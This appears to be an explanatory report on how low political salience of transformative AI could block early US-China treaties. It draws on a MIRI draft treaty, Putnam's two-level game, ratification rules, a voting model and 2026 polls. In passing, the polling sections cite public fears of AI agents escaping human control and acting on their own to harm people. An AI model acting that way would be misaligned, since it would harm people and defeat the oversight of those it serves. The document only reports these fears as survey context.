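# Low political salience of transformative AI as a barrier to early international agreements

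## What is an early bargain over AI, and why might low political attention block it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change economies and the balance of power between states about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several groups of researchers want rival powers, above all the United States and China, to strike an early bargain, meaning an agreement on how to limit or share the technology before any of them pulls far ahead. Much of the debate about such a bargain concerns trust and inspection, but it could also fail because voters, legislators and diplomats may not care enough about the subject to make sacrifices for it, however good the terms. Political scientists use the term salience for the weight people give an issue when they vote, legislate or negotiate, as distinct from what they believe about it.

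The debate often uses two narrower terms: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say superintelligence might exceed humans by as much as humans exceed frogs or fieldmice. They think it may follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that do AI research would help build their own successors.

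These two terms describe abilities, while "transformative" describes effects, which may come years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates three dates: when a system with the ability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when many people use it, and when society measurably changes. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 can therefore both be right. A legislator who waits for visible change is waiting for the last of these dates, but dangerous abilities can matter before they are widely deployed.

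A lead is an advantage in AI that rivals could not quickly overcome. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how a small head start might grow as better AI helps build still better AI. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "decisive strategic advantage", the leader can get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give just as lopsided an advantage, since superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

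Not everyone accepts this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead, and that such leads are hard to gain because catching up is easier than pushing ahead, partly because followers can use the leader's models. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that other states could probably keep rough military parity if the technology spreads as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did. If no lead would last, states could bargain late with little loss.

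### Bargain now, or win first

States can bargain over AI now, while nobody knows who will win and each side has a reason to insure against losing. Or one of them can gain a lead first and use it to set the terms.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that countries should bargain now, because a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources after superintelligence than a 20% chance of having all of them. Both options give the same average share, so this preference depends on each additional share being worth less than the one before. If u(x) is the value of a share x, this means that u(0.2) is greater than 0.2 × u(1) + 0.8 × u(0). For example, if u is the square root, the guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. A rival with an 80% chance of winning also gains from a deal, since a guaranteed 80% is worth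 about 0.89 and its gamble 0.80. Both should therefore sign before either wins, because the winner could then keep everything and would no longer have this reason to share.

Aschenbrenner calls this hope "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break out of any treaty. He wants an American-led alliance to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he believes the United States did with nuclear weapons. A comfortable lead would also let the alliance pause for some months at a dangerous moment. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan would work only if China refrained from a preventive attack while it fell behind, and then either submitted or lost its regime without unbearable harm to the United States. The United States would also have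 to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

### What a costly bargain would contain

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They start from the view that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence serve human interests, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The treaty would begin with the United States and China and add other countries later. No party would build superintelligence or let anyone within its jurisdiction do so, potentially for decades.

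The main limit is on training, the computation that gives a model its abilities. Engineers measure its scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted, between 10²² and 10²⁴ it would require approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ it would be banned. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also gives a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the tuning of a model after its main training.

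These numbers are low. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, according to the same summary, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The ban would begin at less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train successors on anything like the same scale. Scher and colleagues call the figures best guesses.

Other proposals set both lower and higher thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed them and found starting points from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposals differ more in what happens when a threshold is crossed. The paper recommends audits, with a network of national AI safety institutes able to pause projects whose risks are unacceptable. The MIRI draft bans training outright above its highest threshold, which makes it a good example of a deal that would require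 states to give up a lot.

A cap on training computation would not be enough by itself, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, training that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, which is within the permitted range. So the draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but say they see no way to avoid it here.

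Governments would check compliance by monitoring chips, which are harder to hide than software. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, and a well-funded university lab owns roughly that much hardware. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips already in circulation by tracking supply chains and power consumption and following up whistleblowers' reports. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each training run in the monitored range, and a new international technical body could pause a run that alarmed it. A party that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice. To police research, governments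 would interview the people able to do it, an estimated group of only thousands or tens of thousands. They would respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes on the offending facility. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Most of those losses would begin soon after signature and fall on companies and investors who know they would be affected. The benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe, which is difficult to campaign on.

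They also acknowledge that "there does not yet exist the political will" for it. In mid-2025, they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They argue that understanding the danger would create that will, and MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly. In the meantime, the institute proposes less demanding steps, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs would come next, and negotiated limits only after that.

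But waiting is also risky. Chips spread and become harder to find, governments may build secret facilities, and nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce something dangerous. If Scher and colleagues are right about this, low political attention delays a treaty, and each year of delay makes the eventual treaty harder to verify.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, published another such plan, *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would slow development without halting it, so several companies in several countries would keep building larger systems gradually. The slowdown would still need verification, and both governments would have to want it. The group calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

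### Four attitudes that people run together

The complaint that governments "don't take AI seriously" can mean at least four things. Governments may not believe that transformative AI is near. They may believe it is near but not worry about it. They may worry but rank other issues higher. Or they may rank it high but still refuse to give anything up to deal with it.

Rendall and colleagues write that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. But belief alone would not be enough to make AI a political priority. Many people who expect powerful AI soon look forward to it. Others may fear it but think it is fifty years away, and a voter who expects AGI within five years and dreads it may still choose a candidate based on the cost of housing.

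The difference between giving AI high priority and being willing to make sacrifices for an agreement is the easiest to miss. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" presents AI as important, yet his administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation. In this case, high priority works against an agreement. When Scher and colleagues say that leaders who understood the risk would act on it, they assume that belief leads directly to accepting sacrifices. That is a reasonable view of what leaders ought to do, but it is not evidence of what legislatures will do.

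The attitudes can also change at different speeds. Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 New York Times report, headlined "As fears of A.I. catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers", which describes worry rising faster than priority. A treaty needs the last of the four attitudes, acceptance of costs, but polls more often measure the other three.

### The argument as a chain

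The case that low salience blocks early bargains has four links.

1. *Few decision-makers give transformative AI much weight.* This is a claim about priority, so evidence of disbelief or worry cannot settle it. The test lies in what polls show and in what leaders say and do: who believes transformative AI is near, who treats it as a priority, and how do American and Chinese leaders' beliefs differ?

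2. *Costly terms therefore cannot win approval at home.* Political scientists call the set of deals that would pass at home a win-set, and the claim is that on AI the win-set contains only cheap deals. That depends on how domestic politics limits what leaders can agree abroad. History offers two checks. Have legislatures in fact refused treaties because the threat seemed distant, and what happened in the climate negotiations, where attention built slowly?

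3. *Leaders therefore do not offer such terms.* The link breaks if a president can go around the legislature or put off the costs. So it matters whether leaders can make agreements that need no ratification (the US-China dialogue of 2026 is the case to look at), and whether they can sign a treaty now that takes effect only when danger appears.

4. *Attention rises only when one country already has a lead.* By then the country in front has little reason to hold back or share. An accident or a frightening demonstration might draw attention sooner, which would break this link. The tests are which alarming events have led to international agreements, whether AI incidents have been clear enough to move governments, and whether attention really does arrive only after one country has pulled ahead.

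Aschenbrenner objects to an assumption behind all four links, that political attention would help if it came early enough. He expects attention to start the race in earnest, because leaders who grasped what superintelligence could do would also grasp what it would mean to come second. So even if all four links held, it would remain an open question whether more political attention would be enough for a deal.

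## How does domestic politics limit what leaders can agree abroad?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models an AI race as a contest between two countries, each with a single set of preferences. Its listed simplifications include leaving out the political contests inside each country. For instance, the party that holds the White House wants to keep it, and because presidential elections come every four years, it may make short-term choices that go against the country's long-term interest. If voters and legislators care little about transformative AI, their indifference would affect a treaty through these contests.

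*Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), is the best-known account of how domestic politics shapes diplomacy. It opens with the 1978 Bonn summit. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and the Germans complained about how much oil America imported. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra stimulus worth 1% of gross national product, President Jimmy Carter agreed to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. The governments carried out nearly all of these commitments.

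Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it past their colleagues. Schmidt posed as reluctant in public while privately favoring the stimulus. American negotiators occasionally asked other governments to press Washington harder about oil. Putnam argues that foreign pressure alone would not have been enough, and that these domestic allies would very probably have lost without it.

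### Two tables and one deal

Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, a national leader bargains with other governments. Level II is the decision at home about whether to accept the result, which involves legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A concession that makes sense abroad can be ruinous at home.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs in order to take effect, whether or not anybody votes. If labor unions refuse to go along with an austerity program that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, they have in effect refused to ratify it. Negotiators also consult at home before they start and drop ideas they expect to fail, so an unpopular deal can die without a vote. A shortage of defeated AI treaties would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the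 Senate would pass one.

A deal is in a country's win-set if it would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because both countries must approve the same text, and a change by either one reopens the talks. So people at Level II choose between the deal on offer and no deal, even if they would prefer different terms.

Two governments can agree only where their win-sets, the sets of deals each could get ratified at home, overlap. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of something. Country X would ratify any deal that gives it at least 40, and country Y would ratify any deal that gives it at least 30, so X can end up with anything from 40 to 70. If Y's legislature insists on 50, X can get only 40 to 50. If it insists on 65, X could get at most 35, which X would refuse, and the talks fail. Putnam gives the Falkland Islands as an example of such a failure.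 London or Buenos Aires rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons before the war, and Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam gives three influences on its size: the interests and power of groups at home, the rules for approval, and the negotiators' own strategy.

The less people lose when there is no agreement, the smaller the win-set (the range of agreements that could win domestic approval), because they can reject more of the terms on offer. Putnam therefore expects self-sufficient countries like the United States to sign fewer agreements and to bargain harder over the ones they do sign. Low salience has the same effect. People who give transformative AI little weight feel they lose almost nothing when talks about it collapse, even if they tell pollsters it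 is dangerous.

It also matters whether people at home disagree about the goal or only about the risks worth taking for it. In arms control they mostly share the goal. Few people would complain that a treaty cuts the other side's missiles too deeply, so they argue over how far to risk a breakdown in talks to get deeper cuts. Hawks can then only reduce support for a deal. On economic stimulus, bankers may think a deal goes too far while unions think it does not go far enough, so a leader can find support on either side. AI involves both kinds of disagreement. Few people in Washington would object to limits that bound China more tightly than the United States. But some Americans would welcome limits on American companies because they worry about safety or jobs, and a president who wanted a deal could draw on their support, as Schmidt did with German supporters of stimulus.

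Putnam gives an example in which disagreement at home gives leaders more room to bargain abroad. Suppose there are two possible treaties, A and B, and 45% of voters would accept only A, 45% would accept only B, and 10% would accept either. Under majority rule, each treaty would pass with 55%, so both are in the win-set, the set of agreements that could be ratified at home. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, only A could pass. Division is no longer an advantage if ratification takes two-thirds, as it does for American treaties, because neither treaty would pass in the divided country, while the united one could still ratify A.

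Not everyone takes part in the domestic debate over an agreement. When its costs fall on a few groups, those groups usually have special influence over ratification. For a treaty like the MIRI draft, they would be chipmakers, AI companies and their investors.

Putnam argues that a rule requiring more votes to ratify an agreement makes the win-set smaller. Strong party discipline enlarges it, since a leader can count on more support for a compromise. So does insulating decision-makers from domestic pressure, for example through an independent central bank in monetary talks. Helen Milner took up this part of the theory in *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997), which argues that executives and legislatures share power in practically every state and that cooperation becomes harder as their preferences move apart. According to Milner, this internal contest limits cooperation more than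 the fear that another country will cheat or gain too much.

Negotiators can also change the win-set. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty through. Putnam advises judging such concessions by the votes they change. A concession of little value to a country as a whole can decide the matter if it wins over a swing voter, while a much larger one is wasted on a legislator who was going to vote yes anyway. Leaders can also link issues, as they did at Bonn, where faster growth abroad promised jobs that no domestic law could deliver. An American president might similarly combine limits on AI training with a trade agreement, which would give senators with no interest in AI another reason to vote yes. But the package would also face opposition from everyone who disliked the trade agreement.

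All this assumes that the leader wants the deal. Putnam points out that leaders can effectively veto an agreement, and are more likely to seek approval for one when that takes little political capital and the agreement will earn them some credit. Leaders get hardly any credit for preventing a disaster that voters are not thinking about. So a leader might never send a treaty to the Senate, even if it could win approval there.

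Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on the Vietnam peace talks to challenge Putnam's account of the two-level game. It is safest to treat the theory as a list of constraints to look for, rather than a prediction of how a particular leader will behave.

### Breaking a promise without meaning to

Much of the theory of cooperation between states is about governments that sign a deal and then cheat because they benefit from cheating, which Putnam calls voluntary defection. In involuntary defection, a leader intends to keep a promise but cannot, because ratification fails at home. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress refused to approve the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not deliver on a promise he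 made to President Nixon about textiles.

An AI agreement could fail because a government cheats or because a leader cannot get it ratified, and the two problems need different remedies. The inspectors and monitored data centers that Scher and colleagues propose are meant to catch cheating. They would not help if a president signed in good faith and then lost the ratification vote. Putnam argues that doubt about whether a leader can deliver makes a deal less valuable to the foreign partner, who will ask for more in return and may exaggerate the doubt to get it. American inattention could therefore lead China to demand more, even if the president and the Chinese leadership both want an agreement.

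Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a leader chose to break an agreement or was forced to by domestic politics, because a leader who has changed their mind can blame the legislature.

### Who has to say yes

In the United States, a treaty goes first to the Senate's Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report the treaty to the full Senate or do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse at the end of a Congress, so one that the committee ignores stays with the committee. If the committee reports it, senators can attach reservations and other conditions by a simple majority. The final resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part and 60 if only 90 do.

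With full attendance, 34 senators can block a treaty, and 51 can attach conditions that the other government may refuse to accept. Even if the Senate approves a treaty, the president may still decide not to ratify it, as Arthur Rynearson explained in an interview published by the U.S. Senate. Indifference can stall a treaty most easily at the start of this process, because a committee can leave it alone without a vote or an argument.

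In China, the State Council, the central government, concludes treaties with other states. Under the 1990 treaty procedure law (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the president acts on its decision. The law requires ratification for political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese legislation and any treaty whose parties agree that it needs ratification. A treaty limiting AI would probably need ratification on at least one of these grounds.

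The Standing Committee has about 170 members and acts as the national legislature for most of the year. Ordinary bills need a majority of all members, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature. Only one bill has ever failed such a vote, an amendment to the Highway Law, and the committee has shelved four others indefinitely. According to NPC Observer, members are unlikely to depart from whatever the Communist Party leadership decides. The same is probably true of treaties. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) reports that, from January 2023, officials must refer treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them.

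Putnam's concept of ratification also applies to non-democracies. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, ratification would depend on the Party's leaders, and perhaps also on the armed forces and the ministries that would have to carry out a deal. If they want an AI treaty, the Standing Committee is unlikely to block it. If they do not, public worry would matter much less than it does in Washington. Low salience among ordinary citizens is therefore mainly an American problem, while China's willingness to agree depends on what a small group of leaders believes and prioritizes.

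British governments have more freedom. Ministers must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. The Commons can delay a treaty indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, but ministers can override the Lords. As of July 2024, the Commons had never used this power (PoliticsHome, 2024).

Approval is more complicated in the European Union. Member governments, meeting in the Council, usually decide on agreements by qualified majority, though the Council's *International agreements and the role of the Council* lists taxation among the areas that need unanimity. Many agreements also need the European Parliament's consent, but Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) exempts those that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy. If an agreement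 involves both EU and national powers, every national parliament must also ratify it, and Belgium may need regional approval too, as EUR-Lex's *Ratification process* explains. How hard it would be for the EU to join an AI treaty therefore depends a lot on whether lawyers classify the treaty as security policy or as regulation.

### A senator's arithmetic

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A senator has to vote on a treaty to limit advanced AI, and votes yes if

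s × p × r × D > c

Here p is the senator's estimate of the chance of disaster, D is the damage it would do, and r is the share of the risk that the treaty would remove. The product pDr is the expected damage the treaty would prevent. The weight the senator gives the issue is s, from 0 for none to 1 for full attention, and c is what the senator loses by voting yes, in the same units as D.

Let D = 100, r = 0.5 and c = 2. A senator who pays full attention (s = 1) votes yes if p × 50 is greater than 2, which means p must be above 4%. At s = 0.1, p × 5 must be greater than 2, so p must be above 40%, and a senator who thinks there is a 30% chance of disaster votes no. If s is below 0.04, even a senator who is certain of disaster votes no.

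This formula multiplies belief by priority, so doubling either has the same effect. A poll showing that more people fear AI is therefore not enough to show that a treaty has become easier to pass. If the share of voters who fear AI rose from 10% to 20% while the priority they give it fell by half, the senator's vote would be the same as before.

The result assumes that s shrinks the benefit but not the cost. If the senator discounted both by s, it would cancel out and the threshold would go back to 4%. The assumption is reasonable when the costs fall on a few companies that will make sure the senator hears about them, while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone. It is less reasonable for a treaty whose costs are also obscure.

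With s = 0.1, lowering the treaty's cost to c = 0.2 brings the threshold from 40% back to 4%, provided the treaty still removes half the risk. But lower-cost treaties usually remove less risk. If the cost and the share of risk removed both fall to a tenth, the threshold does not change, because it depends on the ratio of c to r. Low salience therefore leaves in the win-set the deals whose cost is low relative to the risk they remove, along with those whose cost nobody notices.

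Suppose all 100 senators put the chance of disaster at 20%, so that each votes yes if s, the weight they give the subject, is above 0.2. Suppose also that s falls in steps of 0.005, from 0.495 for the most attentive senator to 0 for the least. Then 59 senators would vote yes, and the treaty would fail despite majority support because it needs 67 votes.

The pivotal legislator is the one whose vote decides whether the required majority is reached. If senators are ranked from most to least attentive, this is the 67th senator under the two-thirds rule and the 51st under a simple majority. If only the president has to agree, there is no pivotal legislator. The table shows how likely each decision-maker would have to think disaster is in order to agree, assuming the president gives the issue a weight of 0.5.

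| Who must agree | Whose vote decides | Weight given to the issue (s) | Belief in disaster needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 senators | The 67th most attentive senator | 0.165 | about 24% |
| 51 senators | The 51st most attentive senator | 0.245 | about 16% |
| The president alone | The president | 0.5 | 8% |

The last row describes an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate (National Archives, *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*). A president who also gave the issue a weight of only 0.1 would need to believe that disaster was 40% likely, so going around the Senate helps only when the president is more concerned than the Senate is. A treaty needs fewer votes when some senators are absent. If twelve of its opponents stayed away, 88 senators would vote and 59 votes would be just enough.

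### Can a weak position at home be an advantage?

A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can improve the terms for the side that has it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions is in a strong position, because the other side must come closer or go without a deal. Putnam cites the Panama Canal talks, in which the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. He also cites the 1954 negotiations over Trieste, in which the Italian government said that it might lose the next election unless it got something. The British negotiator recalled that this argument almost always worked.

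In the division of 100 units, Y did better when its legislature insisted on 50 instead of 30, but got nothing when it insisted on 65. Schelling warned about this kind of stalemate. Political scientists who later applied Putnam's framework to a range of trade, security and debt negotiations found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and that it usually did not work when they tried. These findings support the original argument less than one would expect from it, but they concern deliberate tactics, whereas a president facing an indifferent Senate has not chosen the constraint.

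Domestic constraints might give the United States a bargaining advantage over China. Putnam expects an entrenched dictatorship to be less able to plead domestic pressure convincingly, so an American president who said the Senate would never allow Chinese inspectors into American data centers would be easier to believe than a Chinese leader who made the same claim about the Standing Committee. The president might then get a deal with lighter inspections on American soil. But this advantage only helps in dividing the gains from a deal that both sides could accept. If the Senate will not approve any serious limits, the president can use it only in talks over minor ones.

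### When leaders benefit from being ignored

Putnam also gives reasons to doubt that more attention would bring support for a treaty. Making an issue political often activates groups who are less worried about having no agreement, which shrinks the win-set. This seems to have happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks, and it is one reason diplomats value secrecy. President Woodrow Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919, when he toured the country in a failed attempt to build support for the Versailles Treaty.

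Public attention might make a treaty harder to pass. In the arithmetic above, a senator with s = 0.5 and the original cost of 2 needs to believe in an 8% chance of disaster to vote yes. If the issue becomes front-page news and s rises to 1, that alone would lower the threshold to 4%. But if the coverage also leads commentators to call the treaty a surrender to China, and the cost of voting yes rises from 2 to 6, the threshold becomes 12%, higher than before the coverage. Attention helps only if it raises the weight of the danger by a larger factor than it raises the cost of voting yes. There is a serious possibility that attention will backfire with AI, since much of the political interest in it is already a demand to beat China.

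On this view, the best time for a modest deal might be before the public is interested. Officials could agree on the less demanding steps that MIRI suggests, such as advance notice of large training runs, without anybody campaigning against them. In Britain, the government does not even have to notify Parliament of non-binding agreements.

Leaders who escape pressure from voters still have to deal with other groups, including business. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2012) found that business power falls as political salience rises. This finding comes from a book about the rules that govern companies. According to the review *Quiet politics* (2011), managers win when salience is low because they lobby strongly and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. A decade later, Culpepper thought this quiet politics was still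 "alive and well" despite the rise of populism.

Culpepper's finding applies fairly well to diplomacy, although he was not writing about it. The managers with expertise in AI run the companies that a treaty would restrict. Legislators already depend on them to explain what the technology can do, and their companies have plenty of money for lobbying. Low public attention should therefore make it easier for leaders to reach deals that AI companies would tolerate, such as shared safety standards or reports of serious incidents. It would probably make a ban on large training runs harder to agree, because the companies would still be paying close attention and almost nobody else would.

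## Who believes transformative AI is near, and who treats it as a priority?

Surveys can partly test the claim that few of the people with a say over a treaty give transformative AI much weight, and American voters are the easiest group to measure. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

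If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without giving AI priority, only about 2% expect it and give AI priority, or about one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Another 4% give AI priority without calling extinction likely, or about one in eighteen of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes both ratios rough, so the two groups may not differ at all. Voters who expect extinction seem hardly more likely than others to put AI in their top two. About two-thirds of the voters who do put AI there don't think extinction is likely, so they must have other reasons, such as jobs.

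Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Their poll gives some support to this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI with the end of the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the right would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The comparison is limited because that change came on a single day and voters knew whom to blame, while harm from AI may come gradually and without an obvious culprit.

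Another possible explanation is that some of the 27% did not mean much by their answer, since telling a pollster that extinction is likely has no consequences for the respondent.

The priority people give AI can change, though. In early 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

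### Worry in the autumn of 2026

By September 2026, Americans had heard a run of warnings about AI agents escaping human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 11% were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow development without stopping it. In May, YouGov (2026) had already found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast and only 2% too slowly.

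Some of these answers seem to show that people would accept trade-offs, which is the attitude that matters most for a treaty. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. On the pace of development, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

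This does not show that respondents would support a bargain that required sacrifice, because they may not see slower AI as a sacrifice. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A harder test would be whether they would still support limits if their retirement savings fell, if Chinese inspectors came to American data centers, or if the United States gave up its lead in AI.

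Worry has also become more partisan. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. This divide matters more for a treaty than for most laws because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which is hard to reach with one party's votes. If concern grows only among liberals, it mostly adds pressure on the senators who were already easiest to persuade.

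Little of the polling outside the United States is as detailed. Worry about the effects of AI has also been rising in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but again, people can worry about AI without treating it as a priority.

### How the question changes the answer

In June, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and in September, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some of the difference may come from the months between the polls, or from polling all adults instead of registered voters, but much of it probably comes from the wording of the questions. People asked how concerned they are may weigh how bad the outcome would be by how probable it seems, or may simply report how they feel about the outcome. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% can still be very concerned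 about it. So 73% is a poor estimate of how many people expect a catastrophe, and 27% is closer.

The time horizon also matters. In an earlier survey of American adults, an estimated 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The case for an early bargain depends on the shorter period. Answers to a question with no date don't distinguish people who expect the danger in 2030 from people who expect it in 2075. In the same survey, 67% already thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but polls seldom measure whether people think this is near.

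Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The two fears support different kinds of agreement. MIRI's proposed first step, a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, addresses the fear of misuse. Its proposed ban on large training runs mainly addresses the less common fear, that AI will escape control.

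Answers about priority depend even more on how the question is worded. The Argument found that 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues. Five months later, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also reported that a majority of voters called data centers a top issue.

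These numbers can both be right. Suppose each voter picks two issues from a list of 15. The average issue then gets about 13%, so 6% is well below average. Now suppose the pollster instead asks whether each issue was a major factor, and voters say yes to eight of the 15 on average. The average issue then gets about 53%, so 56% is barely above average. The numbers of issues here are invented. A costly treaty would require voters to make trade-offs, and a question that makes them choose is the better guide to what they would trade away.

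The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, and there is good evidence that Americans separate the two. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania put the same questions to a panel of adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in the respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. These last two changes are small enough to be chance. The individual answers of the 1,241 people interviewed in both rounds moved in the same way, so the rise in opposition does not come from having reached different people.

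Hostility to data centers grew by 12 points in four months, while opinion of AI itself did not change. Voters who told the exit pollsters that "AI and data centers" mattered may have been thinking about electricity bills or development on nearby land.

In the spring, 43% of the Annenberg panel expected AI to have a negative effect on American competition with China, 5% expected a positive one, and 30% were not sure. More people were unsure about this than about any of the other twelve subjects, which included jobs, the arts and children's safety. Competition with China would dominate a debate over an agreement with Beijing, and many voters have no opinion on it that a campaign could build on or would have to overcome.

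### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

The midterm elections gave Democrats large majorities in both houses of Congress, and commentators disagreed about how much AI contributed. According to The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, Democrats won partly by using growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had not decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, called it an uncontroversial early verdict that AI decided few votes but that the fight over data centers reshaped policy in many contested places.

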